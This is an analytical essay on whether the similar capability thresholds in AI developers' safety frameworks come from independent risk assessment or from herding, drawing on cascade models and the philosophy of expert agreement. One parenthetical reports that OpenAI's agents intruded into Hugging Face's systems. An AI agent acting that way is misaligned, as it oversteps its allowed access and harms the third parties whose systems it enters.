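# Telling independent agreement from herding in similar AI capability thresholds

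## Capability thresholds and how alike they are

A safety framework is a document in which a developer of advanced AI models publishes its rules for testing those models for severe risks and for responding when a test shows danger. The risks are mostly help with biological or chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Most frameworks describe capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer has to apply stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to help a person with no specialist training make a biological weapon.

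Several developers have published similar capability thresholds. They may have assessed the risk separately and reached similar answers, some may have copied others, or all of them may have drawn on the same advisers, studies or laws. To judge which happened, we first need to know how similar the thresholds are, and that depends a good deal on the subject and on how we compare them.

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) lists three alternatives to capability thresholds. It is a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation. A risk threshold is a stated likelihood or severity of harm. An outcome-based threshold is a detailed attack scenario, and the developer tests how far the model would help someone complete it. The Forum says capability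 thresholds are popular because capabilities are easier to measure than risks and track risk better than the amount of computation does. Any competent team could reach that conclusion independently, so the shared preference for capability thresholds is weak evidence of copying.

Thresholds for misuse usually depend on uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model compared with other available resources. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own uplift trials in biology, scores were 1.82 times the baseline with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had set its warning level in advance at 2 times the baseline. The samples were small and the figures came without confidence intervals, so the gap between 1.97 and 2 means little. Because uplift is a ratio, it falls if the comparison group gets better tools,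 even when the model stays the same.

### The main documents

The research organisation METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. By December 2025 twelve developers had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Sixteen companies had promised to do so at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined them later. For a comparison of thresholds the main documents are these:

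- September 2023: Anthropic published version 1.0 of its policy. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is version 3.4 and took effect on July 8, 2026.
- December 2023: OpenAI followed with a first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), bears the date April 15, 2025.
- May 2024: Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework. Version 3.0, of September 2025, is the one that Anterola and colleagues used in July 2026.
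- Around February 2025: a group of further frameworks appeared, including those of Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. METR quoted from all three in December 2025.

OpenAI's entry could change, because the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. (In the breach, OpenAI's own agents intruded into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.) The old levels stayed in use, and in November 2026 OpenAI rated a new model, GPT-6 Cyber, "Critical" in cybersecurity, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

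OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which serves as its framework under California's law on frontier AI and as its public summary under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Microsoft's 2025 framework has the same title, so the name alone does not identify the document. Texts that developers write to satisfy the same statute will resemble one another, so the Preparedness Framework is the better starting point for finding OpenAI's own judgments.

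### The parts of a biological threshold

Two thresholds can look alike in summary and still fire at different moments. To compare them it helps to split each into five parts:

- how skilled the person is whom the model helps;
- what harm that person could then do;
- what resources the developer compares the model with;
- what word the developer uses for the size of the uplift;
- what the developer must do once a model crosses the line.

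The Forum's brief of May 12, 2025 lists the biological thresholds of its six members, and the table shows the tier from each that concerns non-experts. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The last column is based on the frameworks as METR quoted or summarised them in December 2025 and, for Anthropic, on its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood on May 14, 2025.

| Firm and tier | Actor's skill | Harm | Baseline | Size of uplift | Required response |
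|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Critical Capability Threshold | Not a subject-matter expert | Reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | Other public research or tools | "Material" | Apply appropriate safeguards |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | Basic STEM background | Obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons | Online resources of 2023 | "Significantly" | ASL-3 safeguards, a set standard for security and deployment |
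| Google DeepMind | Low-resourced | Cause a mass casualty event | None stated | "Significantly", with a "substantial" gain in ability | Security and deployment mitigations |
| Meta | Small cells, low or moderate skill | Succeed at complex chemical and biological work | Resources available now, on the Forum's reading | None stated | Stop development if a critical risk cannot be mitigated |
| Microsoft, Critical | Low-skilled | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat | None stated | "Significantly" lower barriers | Mitigation and deployment decisions that fit the risk level |
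| OpenAI, High | "Novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools of 2021 | "Meaningful" | No deployment until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |

All six firms worry about a model that lets people without expert training do something that used to take experts, but they describe those people differently. Google DeepMind described its actor by resources, not education. OpenAI's novice has a basic technical background, and Anthropic's actor has a basic background in science or engineering. Microsoft calls such a person a "medium-skilled" actor and places them in its High tier. Its Critical tier, one level up, covers people with less skill. An assessor who matched the firms' tiers by name would therefore pair thresholds that describe different actors.

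The harms differ in breadth. OpenAI's threshold requires only that a novice be able to create a threat, while Amazon's requires that a non-expert be able to produce a weapon reliably and deploy it, which is much harder and so takes a more capable model. Amazon and Anthropic covered radiological and nuclear weapons in the same sentence, and OpenAI did not.

The baselines take up little of the text, but they affect how much uplift a model is judged to give. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, before chatbots were in general use, and Anthropic compares it with the online resources of 2023. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 novices in 100 could complete some dangerous task with the tools of 2021, 15 with those of 2023, and 30 with a new model. The new model then gives threefold uplift by OpenAI's baseline and twofold by Anthropic's. Amazon's baseline has no fixed year, so the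 measured uplift of any given model shrinks as public tools improve. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a moving baseline can hide a rise in what attackers can do in absolute terms, but it also thinks a fixed year may prove too rigid in the long run, and it leaves the question open.

According to the Forum, every threshold describes the size of the uplift as "significant," "meaningful," or "material," but the Meta text in its appendix contains no such word. The larger problem is that these words set no level, which leaves the hardest part of the judgment open. The Forum concedes that each developer must still decide how much uplift counts as significant, so two firms could use identical wording and still set very different thresholds.

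The companies also differ in how they would respond if a model crossed a threshold. OpenAI would ban deployment, Anthropic would apply a standard it had described in advance, and Meta would stop development if the model reached its critical level and nothing else worked. Microsoft and Amazon promise measures that suit the case.

### Cyberattacks and automated AI research

The thresholds are less alike in the other two main domains. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had no binding threshold for cyberattacks. It listed cyber operations among the capabilities that needed investigation, and said the exact threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the category, as Anterola and colleagues point out. Google DeepMind has one cyber threshold, for models that give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI has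 two. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to cyber operations, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human intervention, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only the goal.

Anterola and colleagues think OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's single level describe roughly the same harm. But OpenAI tests what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much harm would follow, so a model can meet the first and not the second. They find no counterpart to OpenAI's Critical level at the other two firms they compare. Microsoft, which is outside their comparison, has a Critical level for cyber operations, quoted by METR, that also covers novel strategies against hardened targets, though in Microsoft's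 version the model helps an expert attacker and does not act alone. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to meet OpenAI's Critical level.

Two releases in April 2026 show the effect this difference can have. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed every step in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and set up a restricted access programme. Anterola and colleagues note that Mythos Preview's result triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, because the policy had no cyber threshold. Anthropic was free to take precautions, but no published threshold obliged it to.

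The firms all worry about automated AI research, but their approaches to it have little else in common. Through 2025, Anthropic's lower threshold was a model that could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher. OpenAI's was a model as useful as giving each of its researchers a good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind described a model that could automate the work of any of its research teams at comparable cost. Meta set no threshold for automated research and treated it as something that could strengthen other dangerous capabilities.

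The upper thresholds concern the speed of AI progress, and here Anterola and colleagues argue that the firms are closer than they look. Anthropic's line is a doubling of the rate of progress, counted over a year. OpenAI's is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up "for several months". Let capability grow exponentially at a normal rate $r_0$. A year at double speed puts a developer ahead of the old trend by a factor of

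$$e^{(2r_0 - r_0)\cdot 1} = e^{r_0}$$

and $m$ months at five times the speed put it ahead by

$$e^{(5r_0 - r_0)\,m/12} = e^{r_0 m/3}.$$

The two are equal when $m = 3$.

The algebra is sound, but the equality depends on the analysts reading "several months" as three. At six months, OpenAI's condition would require twice as much extra progress on the logarithmic scale. The argument also assumes that both firms start from the same $r_0$, but they define their normal rates differently. Anterola and colleagues' own worked example shows that a model could meet one firm's threshold and not the other's. They estimate that Mythos Preview arrived at a pace 2.66 times Anthropic's earlier trend, which is more than double but well short of five times. The estimate is rough, since they read the scores off a chart and the interval was 134 days. Anthropic would also have to find it plausible that automation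 caused much of the speed-up before its threshold applied.

The developers' thresholds match less closely in cyber and AI research than in biology, which suggests that the developers did not adopt each other's frameworks whole. If they had, all three areas should match about equally well. This doesn't show whether the non-expert biological threshold spread through copying or common advice.

### Fixing the date and the features first

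Developers revise their frameworks often, so a comparison needs a date, and every text in it should be the one in force on that date. The Frontier Model Forum presents its table as accurate for May 2025, but its link for Anthropic leads to the policy of October 15, 2024. The same entry includes CBRN-4, a tier about state weapons programmes that Anthropic added on March 31, 2025, according to the version list in Anthropic (2026). The table's wording of CBRN-3 also differs from the wording METR quotes from version 2.2, which took effect two days after the Forum's brief and changed only a footnote about security. The Forum most likely printed an older version of CBRN-3 next to the newer CBRN-4.

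The slip is harmless for the Forum's purpose, but it would matter to someone counting shared words. In the Forum's text, Anthropic's threshold covers an actor who gets help in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" weapons. In version 2.2, the actor must be able to "create/obtain and deploy" them, which brings Anthropic's threshold closer to Amazon's. Anterola and colleagues made the same mistake in July 2026, when they quoted a threshold for novel weapons that Anthropic had revised in May.

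The features to compare also need to be chosen in advance, because long documents on the same subject will always contain some coincidences. OpenAI's threshold for AI research includes the figure of one fifth of the time. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic counts AI systems as a full substitute for its research staff if they can do the work at a cost "within a factor of 5". Someone looking for matches might think the two fives were significant, even though the first is about speed and the second is about price.

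Chance matches add up quickly. Six firms make 15 pairs, and comparing each pair on five features gives 75 comparisons. If unconnected authors would match on a given feature one time in ten, an assessor should expect seven or eight matches even if the firms had no contact. The assessor can guard against this by listing the features before looking for matches, as with the five parts in the table, and recording mismatches as well as matches.

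### Consensus or patchwork

People who have compared these documents closely describe them very differently. The Frontier Model Forum calls the biological thresholds "slight variations on the same core" and says they reflect an "emerging consensus" among developers and biosafety specialists. It reached this view after discussions that included the developers themselves. It claims full consensus only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled actors, not on the baseline or the size of the uplift.

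Anterola and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of the field as a whole. They say companies have set thresholds "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification", and that the results differ too much for outsiders to compare or check. They accept that the lower biological tier converges across Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but call that convergence "only textual". They have a point, because Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes its own non-expert threshold, and a threshold that its author struggles to apply is a weak shared standard.

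METR lists nine elements that recur across the twelve policies, but adds that "each policy is unique" and reflects its own approach to managing risk. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve.

These readings conflict less than they seem to because they cover different things. The Forum describes one idea in one domain, METR compares whole documents, and Anterola and colleagues examine the exact conditions that would trigger a safeguard. Each also has a reason to favor its reading, since an industry body benefits from consensus and the case for common thresholds depends on the existing ones falling short. The fairest description of the texts themselves is that six firms share an idea about who is dangerous in biology but have not settled how much help is too much. None of the three readings explains how the firms came to share that idea. The complaint about limited justification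 matters most here, because outsiders cannot tell whether a developer had its own reasons if it has not published them.

That gap is a practical problem for a regulator. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the EU's code of practice has its signatories define measurable risk tiers, but neither sets the level at which help with a biological weapon becomes too much. An official who has to decide whether one company's threshold is reasonable will naturally look at what the others chose. Six similar thresholds are strong support if six teams each studied the risk and reached the same conclusion, and the official could then reasonably make the common threshold a legal minimum. If one team did the work and five adopted its answer, the official has only one assessment. Any mistake in it, such as focusing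 on novices when trained biologists were the greater danger, would appear in all six documents and look like confirmation, so the official would do better to commission a fresh assessment before writing the threshold into law.

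## What can make thresholds alike, and what each explanation predicts

An official who faces six similar thresholds has five explanations to choose between, and an invented pair of companies helps to tell them apart. Arden publishes a safety framework in March and Bexley publishes one in September. Both promise stronger safeguards once a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon. The match could have come about in any of these ways:

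- Separate assessment of separate evidence: Arden sets students laboratory tasks and finds that a chatbot helps them a great deal. Bexley knows nothing of that trial. It asks former weapons inspectors to study past attacks, and they conclude that lack of skill stopped most of the attackers.
- Separate assessment of the same evidence: both companies read one published study of novices in a laboratory. Each has its own scientists check the methods and work out what threshold the results support.
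- A common source: both companies hire the same biosecurity consultancy, which hands each of them the same draft. Neither looks into the reasons for it. A law or a published template could have the same effect.
- Imitation: Bexley reads Arden's framework and takes the threshold from it.
- Explicit coordination: staff from both companies meet before either publishes, and agree on the threshold.

Each explanation predicts that something different would have changed Bexley's threshold. If Arden and Bexley relied on separate evidence, a different finding by the inspectors would have changed Bexley's threshold but not Arden's. If they relied on the same study, a different result would probably have changed both. If both thresholds came from a common source, changing Bexley's would have taken a different draft from the consultancy. If Bexley imitated Arden, it would have adopted almost any reasonable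 threshold that Arden wrote. If they coordinated, each influenced the other, so Bexley could have changed Arden's threshold too.

In epistemic agreement, the thresholds are similar because each developer assessed the risk itself and came to a similar answer, whether from shared or separate evidence. Herding means adopting a threshold because others have it, instead of making one's own assessment. Bexley can read Arden's framework without herding, as long as it does its own analysis and would have published something else if the analysis had come out differently.

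Coordination is harder to classify because it depends on what the staff brought to the meeting. If they pooled their trial results, the agreed threshold could rest on more evidence than either company had alone. They may also have wanted a common threshold so that their test results would be comparable. Agreement for that reason isn't evidence that the threshold is right, just as drivers all keeping to the left isn't evidence that the left is safer.

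The parts of a threshold will often have different origins. Bexley could take the novice from Arden, get its baseline from a consultant and choose the required response itself. It is therefore better to ask where each part of a threshold came from than to ask about the framework as a whole.

### Similar choices without copying

Economists have faced the same problem in financial markets, where investors often buy and sell together. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) counts an investor as herding only if knowing what others chose reverses her decision. When people with similar problems and similar information make similar choices, the paper calls this "spurious herding". For example, if interest rates rise suddenly, many investors will want fewer shares, and each would have sold without watching the others. Arden and Bexley are in the same position as these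 investors when they assess the same study.

Bikhchandani and Sharma regard spurious herding as efficient and warn that intentional herding may not be. That judgment applies to thresholds only if the shared information is good. A flawed study can mislead two careful teams in the same way, and their agreement would not reveal the flaw even though neither copied the other.

They also say that small, fairly uniform groups are likely to herd if their members can see each other's choices. Fund managers rarely learn of each other's holdings of a single stock in time to copy them. But AI developers are few, face much the same decision and publish their frameworks, so they could easily herd.

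In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (1983) divide the causes differently, into coercive, mimetic and normative pressures that make organisations alike. Coercive pressure comes from bodies an organisation depends on, such as governments. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, since copying a respected organisation is attractive when nobody knows what works. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members share training and carry the same ideas between employers.

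Mimetic pressure leads to imitation, while coercive and normative pressure mostly work as common sources. Coercion should be easy to spot because laws are public. It also explains less than one might expect here, since neither California's law nor the EU's code sets the threshold levels. Normative pressure is harder for an assessor to detect. If the people who wrote Arden's and Bexley's thresholds learned biosecurity from the same few teachers, the companies have a common source that no document records.

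Organisations do not always converge. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, points out that DiMaggio and Powell never claimed that convergence matters more than divergence. He also reports the view that imitation never produces an identical copy. Small differences between two thresholds, such as OpenAI's 2021 baseline and Anthropic's 2023 baseline, therefore do not rule out imitation.

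### How a cascade forms

Copying can lead a whole group to the wrong answer even if everyone in it reasons well. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives an example with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. A hundred people arrive one at a time, each with a private tip of the same quality, and 99 of the tips favor B. The one person whose tip favors A arrives first and goes to A. The second person's tip for B only cancels the first person's tip, so she also goes to A because of its slight initial advantage. She would have gone there whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and reasons the same way. All hundred end up at A, although their tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

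In what economists call an information cascade, later deciders rationally follow earlier choices and ignore their own information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) calculates how often such a sequence settles on the wrong choice. The model applies to AI developers if we simplify their situation a good deal. Suppose the right threshold concerns either novices or trained biologists, and each is equally likely at the start. Developers choose in turn. Each does private research that points to the right threshold 70% of the time, and sees the earlier choices but not the research behind them. A developer whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

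Say the novice threshold is in fact the right one. The first developer follows its research, so it chooses correctly with probability 0.7.

The second developer can work out from this choice what the first one's research showed. If its own research agrees, it makes the same choice. If its own research disagrees, the two findings cancel and it tosses the coin. The probability that both choose correctly is

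$$0.7 \times (0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.5) = 0.595,$$

and the probability that both choose wrongly is

$$0.3 \times (0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5) = 0.195.$$

In the remaining 21% of cases they choose differently.

The third developer is where a cascade can start. Suppose the first two both chose the biologist threshold and the third developer's research points to novices. Its finding cancels the first developer's. The second developer's choice still counts for something, because it came more often from research than from the coin. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, puts the chance that biologists are the right choice at

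$$\frac{0.595 \times 0.3}{0.595 \times 0.3 + 0.195 \times 0.7} \approx 0.57.$$

The third developer therefore chooses biologists against its own research. It would have chosen biologists whatever its research showed, so the fourth developer learns nothing from its choice. That leaves the fourth in the same position as the third, and it and every later developer choose biologists too. If the first two had disagreed, their choices would have cancelled out, and the third would have relied on its own research, as the first did.

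Each new pair of developers thus has a 79% chance of starting a cascade, and 0.195 of that 0.79 is for a wrong one. In a long sequence the probability of ending on the wrong threshold is

$$\frac{0.195}{0.595 + 0.195} \approx 0.247,$$

or about 25%. A single developer working alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so all the later ones together add very little.

Now let nine developers work without seeing each other's choices, and take the majority. It is wrong if four or fewer of them are right:

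$$\sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{9}{k}\, 0.7^k\, 0.3^{9-k} \approx 0.099.$$

That is an error of about 10%. A majority of three independent developers would be wrong 21.6% of the time, which is already better than a cascade of any length.

The 25% figure depends partly on the assumption that a developer with balanced reasons flips a coin. If it follows its own research instead, a cascade needs two matching findings to start, and the share of cascades that are wrong falls to $0.09/(0.09+0.49)$, or 15.5%. Nine independent developers would still do better. Bikhchandani and Sharma calculate that if private information is right only 55% of the time, the eventual cascade is wrong 43.4% of the time, against 45% for someone deciding alone. Evidence about biological uplift from AI could easily be that weak, in which case a long list of matching thresholds would be hardly better evidence than the first threshold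 alone.

It matters a lot whether developers see each other's evidence or only each other's choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare the two cases. If everyone can see earlier findings, each new finding adds to what everyone knows, even when the developer that made it follows the crowd, and enough contrary findings will eventually change the crowd's choice. A developer that publishes its trial results therefore helps the others more than one that publishes only its threshold. Banerjee adds that people might agree beforehand to keep the first few deciders from seeing anyone else's choices, so that their decisions reveal more private information before copying starts.

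Cascades are also fragile. They rest on very little information, and the people in them know it, so a modest piece of public news can end one. The model therefore predicts that developers in a cascade will quickly abandon a shared threshold when a good new study contradicts it.

The cascade model fits AI developers imperfectly, but in one respect it fits them better than it fits share traders. In a simple stock market, Bikhchandani and Sharma explain, each purchase raises the price until following others brings no gain, so no cascade starts. Thresholds have no price that rises with popularity, and copying a popular one may spare a developer awkward questions. Unlike the decision-makers in the simple cascade model, developers can choose when to publish, pick from many possible thresholds and share some of their reasons. But Chari and Kehoe (1999), as summarised by Bikhchandani and Sharma,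 found that cascades persist even when people can choose their timing, choose from a continuous range of options and share information. The cascade numbers are not estimates for real companies, but the mechanism does not depend on the model's most artificial assumptions.

### Copying so as not to be wrong alone

A developer in a cascade believes that the threshold it copies is probably the better one. In 1990, David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein proposed a more self-interested motive, protecting one's reputation. In their model, as Bikhchandani and Sharma describe it, two investment managers choose in turn, and neither they nor their employers know who is able. Two able managers receive the same informative signal, while incompetent ones receive independent noise. If both managers make the same mistake, their employers can attribute it to bad luck, since able people tend to see the same misleading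 signal, but a manager who makes a mistake alone looks incompetent. The second manager therefore copies the first whatever her own signal is, and the first is happy to be copied.

Bexley could reason in the same way. If its threshold turns out to be too lax but matches everyone else's, its executives can tell a parliamentary inquiry that the whole industry misjudged the risk. If its threshold were unusual, they would have to explain why they chose it. The motive to match is stronger when an official judges each developer by what the others do, just as a fund manager has more reason to stay close to an index when her pay depends on not falling behind it.

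The two kinds of herding are hard to tell apart from outside. Both can start with one early choice and last a long time, and Bikhchandani and Sharma call both fragile. Reputational herding can occur between two companies, while in the cascade model the third company is the first that might copy others against its own research. The follower's private view is a better clue. If Bexley's records show its scientists arguing for a stricter threshold and its lawyers replying that no competitor has one, that would point to reputation. If the scientists wrote that Arden's team probably knew better, Bexley herded for information.

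### When the leader knows more

That last possibility is a hard case, because deferring to someone better informed is often sensible. Suppose Arden's biosecurity team gets thresholds right 90% of the time and Bexley's team 70%. If they disagree, the chance that Arden is right is $0.27/0.34$, or about 79%. Bexley should copy Arden even when its own team disagrees, and its customers will be safer if it does.

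Copying is still herding as defined above, and a copied threshold gives an observer little additional evidence. If Bexley copies automatically, the two matching thresholds are right 90% of the time, as often as Arden's alone. An official who took them for independent judgments would put the chance that they are right at 95.5%. The official would also be relying on Bexley to have judged Arden's expertise correctly. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe markets in which traders follow an early group because they wrongly believe it knows something, and a developer can misjudge a rival's expertise in the same way.

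A threshold is responsive to evidence if different evidence would have changed it, and it is independent if its author's mistakes are unconnected with the mistakes of others. Bexley's copy is responsive, because Arden's threshold is, but it isn't independent. A threshold that Bexley picked by lottery would be independent but worthless, because it wouldn't depend on the evidence. A match should raise an official's confidence only if the second threshold is both responsive and independent to some degree.

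A likelihood ratio measures how much. It is the number of times more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{hypothesis 1})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{hypothesis 2})}.$$

Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 means the evidence should change nobody's mind.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman used such a ratio in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) to decide when a second expert adds weight. For our companies, the ratio is the probability that Bexley would agree with Arden if Arden was right, divided by the probability that it would agree if Arden was wrong. If Bexley judges independently, the ratio is $0.7/0.3$, or about 2.3. If Bexley copies whatever Arden writes, the ratio is $1/1$, so its agreement adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a follower a non-discriminating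 reflector.

The obvious objection to relying heavily on Goldman's extreme case is that few companies copy that blindly. Suppose Bexley's scientists read Arden's reasoning before adopting its threshold. They never reject a sound threshold, and they catch half of the mistaken ones. The ratio becomes $1/0.5 = 2$, nearly as good as independent research by a team that is right 70% of the time. Goldman's formula allows for this because it treats dependence as a matter of degree.

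Jennifer Lackey goes further in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013). She argues that an expert whose belief depends on someone else's can still add weight if the expert holds it autonomously, which involves assessing how reliable the source is, watching for signs of error and taking responsibility for the belief. Bexley would meet this description if it was careful and would have refused a bad threshold.

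Lackey's argument is stronger for followers' checking than for their choice of whom to trust. If five developers each conclude that Arden is reliable because it was first and employs famous scientists, they have weighed the same public facts five times and learned nothing about the threshold itself. An outsider also can't tell from a published framework whether the developer checked anything. Lackey gives a good reason to give some followers' agreement some weight, but a follower has to show what it checked before its agreement counts for much.

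### When consensus reflects knowledge

In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), Boaz Miller notes that people may agree because they share a bias or are fighting a common enemy. He proposes treating a consensus as knowledge only when knowledge is the best explanation of it, and he gives three conditions. Social calibration requires the parties to mean the same thing and apply the same standards of evidence. Apparent consilience requires different lines of evidence to seem to point the same way. Social diversity requires the group to include different kinds of people, which makes a shared interest or prejudice a less likely explanation.

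The biological thresholds do poorly on calibration, because the developers' descriptions of the uplift don't specify how much counts. Consilience would require laboratory trials, expert judgment and the history of past attacks to support the same threshold. Diversity is also doubtful, because a few companies that compete for the same staff and talk to the same advisers could easily share blind spots.

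One can object that Miller's diversity condition would count against six very similar teams even if they knew something from one sound experiment. Apparent consilience can also mislead, for instance if the laboratory trial and the expert interviews both assume that attackers work alone. The conditions work best as reasons for more or less confidence.

They also leave out pressure, which matters for regulated companies. The blog Vridar (2025) suggests, as a rule of thumb, checking whether a consensus is uncoerced, whether the group is large and varied, and whether the dissenters are similar enough for their bias to be obvious. Six developers are not a large group, and because laws now require frameworks, it is reasonable to ask whether their agreement was coerced.

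### Why a match alone cannot settle it

Similar behavior in a group may mean that its members influence each other, or that they are alike and face the same circumstances. In 1993, the economist Charles Manski called the difficulty of distinguishing these explanations the reflection problem. Similarly, someone who knew nothing about mirrors and saw a person and their mirror image move together could not tell whether the image caused the movements or reflected them. Bikhchandani and Sharma report Manski's later conclusion that statistical methods do not, and cannot, remove the problem, because the same outcomes fit several explanations.

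Researchers have often overlooked common causes of similar behavior. The New York Fed (2015) noted that earlier empirical work called any cluster of similar trades herding, although a common reaction to a public announcement would look the same. Concluding from similar thresholds alone that developers are herding, or that they have reached a consensus, would repeat the mistake.

Likelihood ratios show how little a match alone can prove. In the earlier choice between two thresholds, if the research is right 70% of the time, six developers who never see each other's choices all agree with probability $0.7^6 + 0.3^6$, about 0.12. In the cascade model, all six agree whenever the first two do, which has probability 0.79. Unanimity is therefore 6.7 times as probable under a cascade. If the research is right 95% of the time, the probabilities are 0.735 for independent choices and 0.953 for a cascade,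 and the ratio falls to 1.3. When the evidence is clear, developers should agree even without copying, so agreement is almost no sign of it. An assessor who doesn't know how clear the evidence was can't say which ratio applies.

Six matching documents are much stronger evidence for the shared choice if they reflect separate decisions than if they came from a cascade. If research is right 70% of the time, six matching separate choices are $(0.7/0.3)^6$, or about 161, times more probable when the shared choice is right than when it is wrong. In a cascade, the ratio is $0.595/0.195$, or about 3.

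Bikhchandani and Sharma suggest a partial solution, which is to account for the public information everyone had and then see whether any similarity remains. For thresholds, this means asking what a competent team would have written given the known evidence. Any similarity beyond that needs another explanation. Bikhchandani and Sharma add that it is hard to go further without data on what traders expected. Developers may have kept records of what they thought, so an investigator with access to those records has a better chance than an economist with a list of trades.

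The table shows what each explanation predicts for six signs. A number is arbitrary if the reasons for the threshold do not determine it, so independent authors would often choose different ones. The entries are tendencies, and a sign is useful only if the explanations' entries for it differ. For example, common sources and imitation predict nearly the same things about numbers and wording, so to tell them apart an assessor has to look for an older text from outside the companies that contains the same details.

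| Sign | Separate evidence | Same evidence | Common source | Imitation | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Each threshold follows its developer's own findings | Thresholds follow the shared study | Thresholds follow the advice, template or law | The follower publishes after the leader, perhaps before it has evidence | Thresholds follow a meeting or joint promise, often close together |
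| Identical arbitrary numbers | Rare | Rare, unless the study contains the number | Common, and the source has them too | Common, and the leader had them first | Common in the parts they agreed on |
| Copied wording | Standard technical terms only | Terms from the study | Phrases from the source | Phrases that first appeared in the leader's text | Phrases from a joint draft |
| Shared omissions | Few, apart from risks nobody could yet assess | Risks the study did not cover | Gaps in the source | Gaps in the leader's framework | Matters on which they could not agree |
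| Revisions after one developer moves | Each revises when its own findings change | Several revise after new public evidence, with no fixed leader | Several revise after the source changes | Followers revise after the leader, without new evidence of their own | Developers revise together or by arrangement |
| Records of the decision | Own trials, and alternatives the team rejected | Separate analyses of one study | The adviser's drafts, or legal memos | Comparisons with the leader's text | Minutes and shared drafts |

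## Whether the thresholds came before the evidence

Timing is the easiest sign to check, because frameworks and studies both carry dates. If a developer published a threshold before a study had produced any results, the threshold cannot rest on that study. An assessor can check this in three steps:

1. Find the earliest text that contains the threshold itself, which may be later than the developer's first framework.
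2. List the studies that could have supported it, with two dates for each: when the results could first have reached the developer, and when the researchers published them.
3. Ask what the drafters could have known, allowing some weeks or months between the last serious changes to the text and its publication.

The second step needs two dates for each study because developers run tests they never publish, and they sometimes supply models or money for other people's studies and hear the results early. If a threshold appeared between a study's two dates, we can't tell from timing alone whether the study influenced it.

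The threshold on biological help to non-experts is the one that developers share most closely, so it is the natural one to date.

### What the drafters could have known in 2023

Anthropic published the first framework on September 19, 2023, but it didn't include the non-expert threshold. Anthropic promised stronger safeguards for any model that would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm" compared with search engines and textbooks. The definition didn't specify how much training the attacker would have, although Anthropic expected non-state attackers to benefit first. In OpenAI's beta framework of December 2023, the High level covered a model that would let anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic's policy described a similar person by October 2024. An assessor who dated Anthropic's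 non-expert threshold by its first framework would place it about thirteen months too early and credit Anthropic with a feature that OpenAI published first.

The best-known public evidence in 2023 was a classroom exercise at MIT. Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, asked three groups of people without a scientific background to test whether chatbots would help them cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had named four candidate viruses and outlined how someone might obtain them. Soice and colleagues found this alarming, but wrote that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through the whole process. They called the exercise qualitative, and it had no comparison group working without chatbots, so it couldn't show whether chatbots helped more than a search engine would.

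An uplift threshold requires comparing a model's help with the help available from the internet. When OpenAI reviewed the research in January 2024, it could name only one study that had made this comparison, a RAND study that had just come out. Neither 2023 framework, then, could have been based on a published measurement of uplift.

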